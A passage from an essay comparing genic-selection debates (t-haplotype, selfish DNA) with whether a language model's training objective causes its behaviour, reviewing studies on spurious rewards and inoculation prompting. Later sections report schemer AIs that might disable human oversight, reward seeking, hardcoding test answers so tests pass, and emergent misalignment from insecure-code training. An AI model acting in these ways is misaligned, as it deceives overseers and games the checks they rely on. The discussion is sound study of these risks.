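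The lower transmission of t in matings with carrier females is not enough to explain the gap. Even if male carriers pass t to only 73 per cent of their embryos in those matings, the model predicts that 58 per cent of adults will be carriers. The extinction of whole breeding groups, which Lewontin and Dunn added to their model, might also help explain it, at least for variants that leave t/t males alive but sterile.

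*Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* links a decline of t in a wild population to polyandry, in which females mate with several males. A carrier male is at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with a normal male's, because fewer of them work. If he passes t to 90 per cent of his offspring and his t sperm are unharmed, he has only 56 per cent as many working sperm as a normal male. If a female mates with one of each, and every working sperm has an equal chance, he fathers 36 per cent of the litter instead of half. If every female mated this way, the number of carriers would grow by 14 per cent per generation instead of 40 per cent while t was rare, and any further reduction in carriers' fitness of more than one-eighth would eliminate t.

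In that situation, the t-haplotype still gains over + within each carrier male, but the carrier has fewer offspring than his competitors. A biologist needs both facts to predict how common t will be, so one can accept genic selection in this case without accepting that it explains everything about the case.

### Two tests for genic selection

Sober and Lewontin accepted t as a real case of genic selection, although it does not easily meet their uniform-effect condition. In a male, a t paired with a + leaves 1.8 copies, where a + in its place would leave 1. A t paired with another t leaves none, where a + in its place would leave 0.2. The direction of the effect therefore reverses, as it does with S. To classify t this way, Sober and Lewontin would have to apply the condition to transmission alone, where t gains in males and makes no difference in females.

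Sober later adopted a definition that avoids this difficulty: genic selection occurs when genes in the same organism differ in fitness, just as selection among organisms occurs when organisms in the same group differ in fitness. The driver fits this definition because D leaves 1.8 copies and d leaves 0.2 through the same animal. S does not fit it, because S and A leave equal numbers of copies through a heterozygote.

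The two tests give different results for the population in which each S lowers survival by 0.17 whatever allele it is paired with. Under the uniform-effect condition, there is selection against S. Under Sober's later definition, selection occurs only among organisms, because a heterozygote's death destroys one copy of each allele. Okasha had suggested that "genic selection" might be ambiguous. It could mean that an allele has a consistent effect on fitness, or that alleles in the same body have different fates.

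Sober's later definition fits the idea of an interactor, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can exist at any level, including that of the gamete, chromosome or gene. In a carrier male, the sperm are good candidates for interactors because they swim separately and one can succeed where another fails. Every gene in a successful t sperm benefits on that occasion, but genes on other chromosomes get into t sperm and + sperm equally often, so only genes that stay with t keep gaining from generation to generation.

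Some of those genes may contribute nothing to t's advantage. A neutral variant locked inside one of the inversions would leave 1.8 copies for every 0.2 left by its rival, as t does, but it would not be selected for, just as M, the neutral companion of S, was not. We therefore cannot tell from a difference in fitness between genes in the same organism which gene causes the difference. Geneticists have made progress in identifying the causal genes by studying rare partial t-haplotypes, which contain only some of the relevant factors.

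Direct intervention can provide stronger evidence. In *Female- or male-biased offspring generated by targeted distortion of sex chromosome transmission*, Bauer, Koch and colleagues (2025) altered how genetically modified mice transmit their sex chromosomes, producing female-biased or male-biased offspring.

Biologists call genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome "outlaws". Sterelny and Kitcher used them as counterexamples to the view that selection is always for traits of organisms. Someone who holds that view could reply that the carrier male does have a relevant trait, because he disables half his own sperm. But this trait does not give him more offspring and may give him fewer, so selection among males cannot explain why the trait spreads. Outlaws therefore refute the view, but Sober and Lewontin did not hold it.

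### DNA that multiplies within the genome

A stretch of DNA can also gain without displacing a rival at its own locus. Transposable elements are sequences that can insert themselves, or copies of themselves, elsewhere in the genome. In 1980, Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, and independently W. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, argued that such "selfish DNA" can spread without contributing anything to the organism's traits.

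Suppose that in each animal that inherits one copy of an element, the element has a 1 per cent chance of adding a second copy on an unrelated chromosome before the animal makes sperm or eggs. Each sperm or egg then carries 0.505 copies on average instead of 0.5. While the element is rare, its numbers grow by 1 per cent per generation and double in about 70 generations. If each copy reduced its bearer's number of offspring by 2 per cent, the element would instead decline by about 1 per cent per generation.

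A transposable element is a purer case than the t haplotype because it need not damage anything. Its advantage is that it is copied more often than the DNA around it. But a genome full of useless sequences does not show that selection favoured each of them. A broken element that can no longer move may have become common by chance or because it lay near a beneficial gene. Researchers have to show that a sequence multiplies, or once did, before they can credit its spread to this kind of selection.

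### Some selection, or all of it

The narrow claim, that some selection takes place among genes within organisms, therefore rests on evidence about particular mechanisms. Breeders can compare crosses in which the father or the mother carries t, and microscopists can watch the sperm. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* reports that biased transmission appears common in plants, fungi and animals, though its prevalence in livestock and humans is still poorly known. It may also have happened more often than the known cases suggest, because a driver that does no harm quickly replaces its rival, and crosses can't reveal a bias once every animal has two copies of the driver.

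The evidence needed for the broad claim that all selection is genic depends on what the claim means. Algebra is enough to show that biologists can always describe selection with fitnesses for alleles, provided that they record the alleles' surroundings. Showing that a particular allele affects survival takes experiments, such as replacing A with S. Neither the algebra nor the experiments show that alleles in the same body compete as t and + do. The evidence suggests that S and A do not, since an AS parent passes S to half its children on average.

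Meiosis usually gives the two alleles in a heterozygote equal shares, which also helps to explain why natural selection produces organisms that work well. With equal shares, an allele cannot gain over its partner by damaging the body or the sperm they share. Apart from chance and hitchhiking, it can spread only if it helps the bodies that carry it, or other bodies with copies of it, to survive and reproduce. With a share of 0.9, D could spread while reducing the population's output by three-quarters. If most selection were of that kind, biologists would have much more trouble explaining eyes, wings and hearts.

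## Is a training objective a record of training or a cause of behaviour?

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Some people therefore call it "just a next-token predictor". Like the claim that all selection is genic, this describes a complicated process in terms of its smallest units, and is correct but incomplete. "Trained to predict the next token" can mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that the probability of any text can be calculated one token at a time, that prediction errors shaped the model during training, or that reducing those errors drives the model's behaviour when someone uses it.

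### How prediction errors change a model

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that it uses to turn a sequence of tokens into probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a computer runs the model on existing text and compares its probabilities with the token that comes next. If the model gave that token a probability p, the loss is −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and 0.2 gives 1.609. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the total loss as the sum of these terms over every token of every text, with each probability depending on all the tokens before it.

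The computer then calculates the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − step size × slope of the loss at θ

Suppose a toy model has one weight, θ, and two possible tokens, "rain" and "snow". It gives "rain" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. If the next word in the text is "rain", the loss is 0.693 and its slope is −0.5. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.5, the probability of "rain" rises to 0.622 and the loss falls to 0.474.

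Developers usually train a model further after pretraining. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two common methods. Instruction tuning uses selected pairs of instructions and responses, while reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward based on people's preferences. Lin stresses that both methods change the weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter.

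In training by reward, the model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. This method doesn't require a correct next token. Suppose the toy model gets a reward of 1 for writing "rain" and 0 for writing "snow". Its expected reward is the probability of "rain", and the slope of that reward at θ = 0 is 0.25. A step size of 2 would move θ from 0 to 0.5, the same value it reached after the step of next-token training. The loss and the reward are both training objectives, meaning quantities that a training procedure computes and uses to adjust the weights.

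### Every source of text has a next-token description

If a source of three-word sentences begins with "Cats" half the time, follows "Cats" with "chase" one time in five, and follows "Cats chase" with "mice" nine times in ten, the probability of "Cats chase mice" is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that next-token probabilities determine the probability of any string of tokens. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for anything that produces text, including a person.

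One machine draws a card at random from a box and reads aloud the sentence on it. Another machine has no cards and chooses each word by lottery, with odds that depend on the words already spoken. If those odds match the frequencies on the cards, both machines are equally likely to produce any given sentence. But an experimenter could tell them apart by changing a word partway through. If the card reads "Cats chase mice" and she replaces "Cats" with "Dogs" after the first word, the card machine still continues with "chase mice", because the card fixed the whole sentence at the start. The lottery machine chooses a word that can follow "Dogs".

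A language model produces output the way the lottery machine does. It returns probabilities for one token, a program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This does not show how the model arrives at the probabilities. A third machine could keep all the cards, count those that match the words so far, and use them to calculate the odds for the next word. It would output one word at a time but use whole sentences to choose each word. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states that fitting a distribution does not by itself identify the mechanism that produced it.

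The next-token description doesn't predict a particular model's behaviour either. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that models' confidence and explanation length shifted systematically with a variable the experimenters controlled, and that the shifts differed between models. Someone who knew only that the models predict tokens could not have foreseen these results.

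Next-token probabilities are like the contextual allele fitnesses in the genetic dispute. A list of how common each word is overall would be like a marginal fitness, and would not distinguish "Cats chase mice" from "mice chase Cats". The full set of conditional probabilities specifies which texts occur and how often. That completeness does not show that the probabilities are causes, because the contextual fitnesses of the neutral variant M were also complete, and M had no effect on anyone's survival.

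### The loss as a cause of the weights

Sickle-cell disease killed people long before anyone calculated the marginal fitness of S, but in training the computer calculates how the loss changes with each weight and uses the result to change the weights. If a programmer reversed the sign of the loss in the toy model, the same text would move θ to −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the probability of "rain" would fall to 0.378, so the loss is a cause of the weights by Woodward's test.

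More exactly, the cause is the slope of the loss. Adding 5 to every loss would raise every loss figure in the training log but produce the same weights, because the slopes would not change. The average loss curve that engineers watch during training is therefore only a record, unless someone acts on it, for example by stopping the run.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and most learning algorithms in a single form:

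Δθ = M·f + b + ξ

Here f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, M rescales the step, b covers other influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, θ is a population's average traits, f is the slope of fitness on those traits, and M contains the traits' variances and covariances. In plain gradient descent, M is just the step size, and b and ξ are zero. Frank derives the equation from the Price equation and calls it a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis.

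Frank also distinguishes the Price equation from a learning algorithm by what each takes as given. Any process of change has a starting state, a rule and a final state. The Price equation takes the starting and final states as given and defines fitness from them. When S falls from 0.3 to 0.259 in a generation, its relative fitness is 0.259 / 0.3 = 0.86, and it would also be 0.86 if a shipwreck had caused the same fall. A learning algorithm takes the starting state and the rule as given and calculates the new state. A training run can still be described afterwards in Frank's form, but the description would fit just as well if a technician had typed in the new weights by hand, so the shared equation is no evidence that the loss is a cause. The evidence is that the training program contains the rule and follows it.

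Averages can still hide opposing influences in training, as they do at the sickle-cell equilibrium. Suppose a model with one weight, θ, is trained on two examples with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². At θ = 0, the first gives a gradient of −2 and the second +2. The average is zero, so training on both together leaves θ where it is, although either example alone would move it. If both examples instead had a loss of θ², each gradient at θ = 0 would be zero. The average gradient is 2θ for both pairs at every θ, so an engineer couldn't distinguish the pairs from a log of average gradients, but could by removing one example. With a step size of 0.1, training on (θ − 1)² alone moves θ from 0 to 0.2, while training on θ² alone leaves it at 0.

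But a program that trains on both examples at once calculates their average gradient and applies it to θ, so the average is a step in the causal process. In a malarial population, by contrast, nothing calculates an average before anyone lives or dies. If the program took the examples one at a time, it would not use the average. Starting at 0, θ would move to 0.2 after the first example and to −0.04 after the second. So whether the average gradient is a cause or only a summary depends on how the program works, which an engineer can look up.

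### After training ends

Lin explains that once developers have frozen a model's weights, it doesn't keep learning while people use it. Writing an answer involves no loss, because there is no existing text to compare the answer with. The objective can then affect what the model writes only through the weights, which screen off the objective from behaviour much as a moth's colour screens off its alleles from survival.

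In the toy model, which is an extreme case, next-token training and reward training can both leave θ at 0.5. Both models then give "rain" a probability of 0.622, so no test of the finished models could show which objective produced which. The objective is still a cause of the behaviour, since a different one might have left different weights, but it is a distant cause. The training method alone cannot establish that a model wrote something *in order to* lower its loss. That further claim requires the model's weights to contain some computation that represents the loss and selects outputs that reduce it.

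Weights do not determine behaviour on their own either. A program that always picks the most probable token would make the toy model write "rain" every time, while one that samples tokens according to their probabilities would make it write "rain" 62 per cent of the time. Hidden instructions, search tools and filters also affect what a chatbot writes. Lin says that people who call such a system "just autocomplete" confuse the training objective with the deployed system, although each call to the model is still a next-token prediction.

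All this assumes that training stops. The essay *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning and acting are separate in an agent with a training cut-off, but happen together in one that learns continually, as people do. If a system kept adjusting its weights in response to a reward while people used it, the objective would keep affecting its behaviour.

### The comparison with the gene's-eye view

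In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare the "next token's eye view" of large language models (LLMs) with the gene's-eye view of evolution and reject both. They oppose Murray Shanahan's statement that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) has since said that "cast as" would have been better than "reduced to", and that readers had more than once mistaken him for a reductionist. (He is not the Shanahan who criticised Sterelny and Kitcher.) With that wording, the statement is close to the rule about probabilities. An exam question can be cast as a text whose next token is missing, whatever the model does to fill the gap.

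Grzankowski and colleagues argue from function that language models are more than next-token predictors. They say nobody calls these models "just number crunchers" because developers optimised the arithmetic for predicting tokens. Similarly, Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy because its makers refined it for play. WD-40, designed to displace water, remains a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers did not redesign it for that. They apply the same reasoning to language models, which developers go on to optimise for answering questions and giving advice.

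This is a good objection to the word "just", because later training has other objectives. But a function that depends on history is not a cause of present behaviour. On this account, the two toy models with θ at 0.5 have different functions, one predicting text and the other earning rewards, even though they would behave identically in all circumstances. The argument also implies that a model with only pretraining is a mere next-token predictor, however well it answers questions.

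They also argue that the reduction loses explanations. Suppose one system has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so next-token prediction alone can't explain why the first is good on pitchers of the 1970s and bad on whisking eggs. That is true, but the obvious explanation is that one learned from texts about baseball and the other from texts about baking, and an account of next-token training can include those texts. Like Sober and Lewontin's arguments against marginal fitness, this argument works against a description that omits the context but is much weaker against one that includes it.

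Grzankowski and colleagues would add that a model also needs internal structure to use those texts. They point to attention heads, the parts of a model that draw on information from many earlier tokens, and say that a system that predicted each token only from the one before might be a mere next-token predictor. But the standard definition makes each probability depend on all the earlier tokens, so using a long context is already part of next-token prediction. They are right that "next-token prediction" doesn't describe the structure that lets a model use that context.

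The comparison with biology is less secure. Grzankowski and colleagues present the gene's-eye view in its monist form, as the claim that genes are the only units of selection, and say it is generally agreed that this no longer explains enough. They do not answer Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters, who held that a gene-level account can be correct without being the only correct one. A pluralist about language models could likewise accept both a next-token account that includes the context and an account in terms of sentences or topics. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* takes a similar view, arguing that too much emphasis on next-token prediction confuses levels, and that people are also predictors at the levels where models are.

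Grzankowski and colleagues cite a formal link between evolution and reinforcement learning to show that the likeness is more than superficial. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, a learner tries responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed, so the weights change like the frequencies of types in a population under selection. The link is sound, but it doesn't extend to pretraining, where the text supplies the next token whether or not the model would have produced it.

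Training on text and training on reward can differ greatly in how strongly they favour an unlikely token. Suppose a model gives some token a probability of 0.001. If that token comes next in a training text, the slope of the loss with respect to the token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) has a size of 0.999. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 only when it writes the token itself, the slope of its expected reward is 0.001 × 0.999, a thousand times smaller, because it rarely writes the token. An advantageous allele also increases slowly when rare, since only existing copies can multiply.

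Training by reward resembles selection in another way. The pretraining loss has a separate term for each token in a text, but a reward may be a single score for a whole answer. That score then affects all the answer's tokens, just as a body's survival and reproduction affect all its alleles. If a correct answer happens to begin with "Well", the update makes "Well" more probable, even though the word didn't help make the answer correct. Over many answers this effect tends to cancel out, provided "Well" is equally common in good and bad ones.

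### Reward and what goes along with it

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a system trained by reward need not come to aim at reward. He called an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which are likely to be about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes this strengthening, but that gives it no reason to press the button if its decisions have never depended on such strengthening.

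Turner considered the objection that training selects agents for high reward. He replied that the same reasoning fails for evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes without producing organisms that aim to do so. He also pointed out that selection for reward favours whatever goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object it ever encounters, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking the goal.

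Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of helps make this more precise. An agent's habit of seeking red objects causes it to earn rewards, so the habit is not a passenger like M. But the redness of the goal makes no difference to the reward. An experimenter could show this by painting the goal blue and something else red. An agent that seeks the goal would still earn rewards, while one that seeks red would go to the wrong place.

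Turner's argument refutes an inference, but it doesn't show that trained systems never aim at reward, and he said that some might. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to reinforcement learning methods whose updates directly adjust how the agent chooses actions. He also had not analysed what happens when reward training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model may have been trained on a lot of text about rewards and training before it receives any reward. Reward training could then strengthen computations about reward that already exist, whereas his robot had none at the start.

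In the behavioural selection model of AI motivations, from December 2025, the question is one about causes. Alex Mallen, in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes the model as a graph of the possible consequences of an AI's actions. One consequence is that the "cognitive pattern" behind an action keeps its influence when people use the AI. The model is used to find the patterns whose actions in training do most to bring this about, on the hypothesis that those patterns are more likely to survive training.

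Mallen lists several candidate patterns. One might aim at reward, or at keeping its influence, for its own sake. Another, which Mallen calls a schemer, might want influence only as a means to some long-term goal. A third might be a "kludge" of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as making software tests pass by writing the expected answers into the program. At their best, all would behave the same way in training, but they could differ greatly in use. A schemer might try to disable human oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies so unlike anything in its training.

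Because the graph shows what leads to what, it can represent selection for a pattern, which Frank's equation cannot do without further assumptions. But if an objective rewards all these patterns equally, we can't tell from it which one an AI has, just as we couldn't tell from equal marginal fitnesses which population had heterozygote superiority. Mallen adds that the causal model leaves out an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main source of its motivations.

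### The case for explaining behaviour by the objective

Even so, the objective can explain a model's behaviour better than the weights do. A complete list of the weights would determine the model's probabilities for every text, but nobody could read from the list why it answers as it does. The list would also describe only one model, whereas the objective and the training texts can explain why models with very different starting weights end up alike. For example, the average of the losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² is θ² + 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update on both examples multiplies θ by 0.8. After twenty updates, a starting value of 5 has become 0.06 and a starting value of −3 has become −0.03, so the starting weight explains almost nothing about where θ ends up.

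Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, states a comparable result for text. Minimising the expected loss gives a model exactly the next-token probabilities of its training texts if it can represent them, and otherwise the closest ones it can represent. Suppose that "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" in 70 per cent of cases and with "sofa" in the rest. A model that gives "mat" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. The objective therefore explains why a well-trained model's probabilities match the frequencies in its texts, however the model computes them.

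A training objective can also explain abilities. If the training texts contain many different multiplications, such as 37 × 48 = 1,776, a model can have a low loss on them only if something in it usually gets the answers right. "It was trained to predict the next token" therefore helps explain why the model can multiply, although most people would expect it to explain why the model can't.

The objective does not determine how the model multiplies. The model might have memorised the answers or learned a general method, and its loss on the training texts could be the same either way. The difference would show on problems with larger numbers than any in those texts, for which the objective imposed no requirement during training. Explanations from the objective are therefore most reliable for inputs like the training data. They also need the right comparison, since a behaviour might instead come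 from the texts or the model's design. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared models of the same design trained on either prediction or feedback about correctness, and found that models trained on the two objectives captured different information.

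## Experiments that vary the objective and its surroundings separately

Saying that a training objective gave a model an ability implies that the model would lack that ability if it had been trained on a different objective, with everything else unchanged. On an interventionist theory of causation, experimenters can test this claim by changing one part of training at a time. They rarely get a clean comparison, because changing the objective often means changing the training method too. But since 2022 they have varied the reward, the optimiser, the instructions and the model more or less separately.

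### Equal losses, unequal abilities

If pretraining loss determined what a model can do, two models with the same loss would do equally well on later tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial text that included sentences from a randomly generated grammar. Their models learned to fill in a hidden word rather than predict the next one. Because the researchers knew the rules behind the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss (3.196 for the grammar) and train models almost to that point. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

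| | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with a term added to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact probabilities used as activations | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row represents a model that looks up the correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss, but the classifier did worst on it. The grammar was easier to identify from an ordinary model's activations than from the correct probabilities.

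The comparison in the second row changes the objective, because the spoiling term is part of what the training program minimised. Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison that changed only the number of training steps. They kept training some models after the loss had stopped falling, and accuracy continued to rise, by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar and 4.0 on another artificial source. At almost the same loss, larger models also beat smaller ones by 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the source.

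The loss can keep changing a model after the loss curve levels off, because the curve shows an average. Suppose again that "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" 70 per cent of the time, and that a model with one weight already gives "mat" its correct probability of 0.7. With a step size of 1, each "mat" in the training text raises the weight by 0.3 and each "sofa" lowers it by 0.7. These changes average zero (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7), but the weight never stops moving. In a large model, many settings of the weights have the same minimal loss. Liu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this movement carries the model towards "flat" settings, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on the later tasks.

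Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, found a similar gap in three-billion-parameter models trained on a mixture of real texts. An ordinary optimiser reached a loss of 1.606 and their own method reached 1.602, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 44 per cent with the ordinary optimiser and 59 per cent with their method. Their method also raised the average over eight tests from 37.1 to 40.3 per cent, although accuracy on one set of science questions fell by 3.2 points.

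They argue that what matters is whether the best weights for different sources of text lie close together. Suppose that each source has a loss of (θ − m)², where m is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that a model trains on two sources. If both have the same m, θ settles at m and the training loss is 0. If they differ, θ settles at 0 and the training loss is 1, so the training loss averages 0.5. On a new source, the loss averages 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, or 1.5 overall. If every source instead had a loss of θ² + 0.5, the training loss and the loss on a new source would both be 0.5.

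To bring the best weights closer together, their program takes several small steps on a copy of the model, one batch of text at a time, and passes the total movement to the ordinary optimiser. Because each gradient is calculated after the previous step has moved the weights, the order of the steps matters, as it did for the two toy examples. Chen and colleagues show that the method approximately minimises

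γ·Σ L_i − γ²·((K − 1)/4K)·Σ cos(∇L_i, ∇L_j)

Here L_i is the loss on source i, K is the number of sources, γ is the size of the small steps, and the cosine measures how closely the gradients of two sources align. Because the second term is added to the objective, *Nexus* compares two objectives that look the same on the usual loss curve, rather than two outcomes of one objective. The added term can also hurt performance when γ is large. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.10 increased average accuracy from 38.2 to 40.2 per cent, but at 0.40 the loss rose to 1.622 and accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

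A model with a higher pretraining loss can even perform better after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step, in a one-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo-2 family. The pretraining loss was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After further training on reasoning tasks, the two models with the higher losses did noticeably better. Across all the paper's runs, though, a lower pretraining loss tended to go with better later performance.

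None of these experiments removed word prediction, so they cannot measure how much of a model's ability came from it. They show that models with the same loss can have quite different abilities, and that size, training time and the method of updating the weights all help determine which abilities a model has.

### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, changed the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes several answers to each problem, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

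| What earned a reward | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | +21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | +13.8 |

When every answer got a reward of 0, the model did not change, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward. The gains therefore depended on rewarding some answers more than others, but mostly not on whether those answers were right.

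The result did not hold for other model families. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models, and the Llama and OLMo2 models generally stayed the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training texts were collected, correct rewards worked clearly better even for Qwen.

They pointed to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before the experiment. In 65 per cent of its answers, it reasoned in Python code without running the code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the others 28.0 per cent. After training with random rewards, over 90 per cent of its answers used code. But if the two success rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy only from 49.4 to 60.9 per cent. More frequent use of code alone can therefore explain at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points.

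In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen such a habit. GRPO has a "clipping" rule that limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the rule with a 20 per cent limit. Averaged over random rewards, clipping pushes a token's probability back up if it falls more than 20 per cent below its old value, and back down if it rises more than 20 per cent above. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6. A token at 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping can only push it up. On this account, tokens that were already very probable gain even from random rewards. Clipping is part of the quantity that GRPO maximises, so the training objective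 can push the model in a consistent direction even when the rewards are random.

Critics questioned the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in this and similar papers with official and standardised results. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog summary of the paper, gives the starting accuracy as 49.4 per cent, while the critics' comparison gives 64.3 per cent. Measured from the higher figure, random rewards added about 6.5 percentage points and correct rewards about 14. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions came in the official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement came from learning to handle that format.

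They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data probably included the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 per cent of a problem from that test, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis.

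To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined it. This is good evidence that correctness can matter, but the correct and random rewards also differed in form. The correct reward was graded by how close an answer came, while the random reward was either 0 or 1.

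*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes another explanation, that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, treats clipping, memorised answers and model strength as competing explanations. It leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

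Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the explanation lies in the answers or in the model that learns from them. They used two versions of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one after a little further training on selected texts. Each version wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned rewards to the answers at random. They then trained both versions on both sets, 16 times each, with identical rewards.

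| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more with either set of answers. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. But the run that reached 80 per cent was exceptional, since the 16 runs in that group ended at an average of 18 per cent.

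The instructions in the training prompts also affected accuracy. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens, so the prompts contained no problem to solve. A model that started at 20.5 per cent accuracy on real problems reached up to 68.5 per cent when the prompts still included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning. Without that instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

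How much the correctness of rewards matters depends on how far the model has been trained. Early in pretraining, correct and random rewards each added about half a point. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3. Across twelve versions trained further, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with the largest gain coming after only a little further training. As with S and its partner allele, one can't state the effect of the reward without saying what it is combined with. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards clearly taught the model something that random rewards did not. Where random rewards worked, earlier training and the prompt had supplied most of what the model needed.

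### The same answers after a different instruction

Developers can also keep the answers a model learns from and change only the request before them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this to stop models from picking up bad habits from flawed training examples. If a model learns to answer ordinary requests with programs that pass the tests supplied with a task but fail on any other input, it may cheat in later work. Wichers and colleagues rewrote the training requests to ask explicitly for code that works only on the supplied tests. They report that the models then learned less of the unwanted behaviour, with little loss of the skills the training was meant to teach.

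The formula for the loss is the same as before, but it depends on the probability of an answer *given* a request. Suppose a model would write a cheating program with a probability of 0.1 after an ordinary request and 0.8 after a request to cheat. If we treat the program as a single choice, the slope of the loss with respect to its score has a size of 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so training has less to change when the request is to cheat. This fits another of their findings, that the requests that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training were also the most effective at preventing the model from learning it.

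The learned behaviour may remain tied to the request, however. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined this using "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They compared these with the original GPT-4.1 and with copies trained on secure code. The eight copies trained with this prompt still gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, including a benign one.

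The benign prompt is the important case because a model that behaves badly when told to be evil may only be following instructions. The comparison with copies trained on secure code also makes it unlikely that just any further training would have had the same effect.

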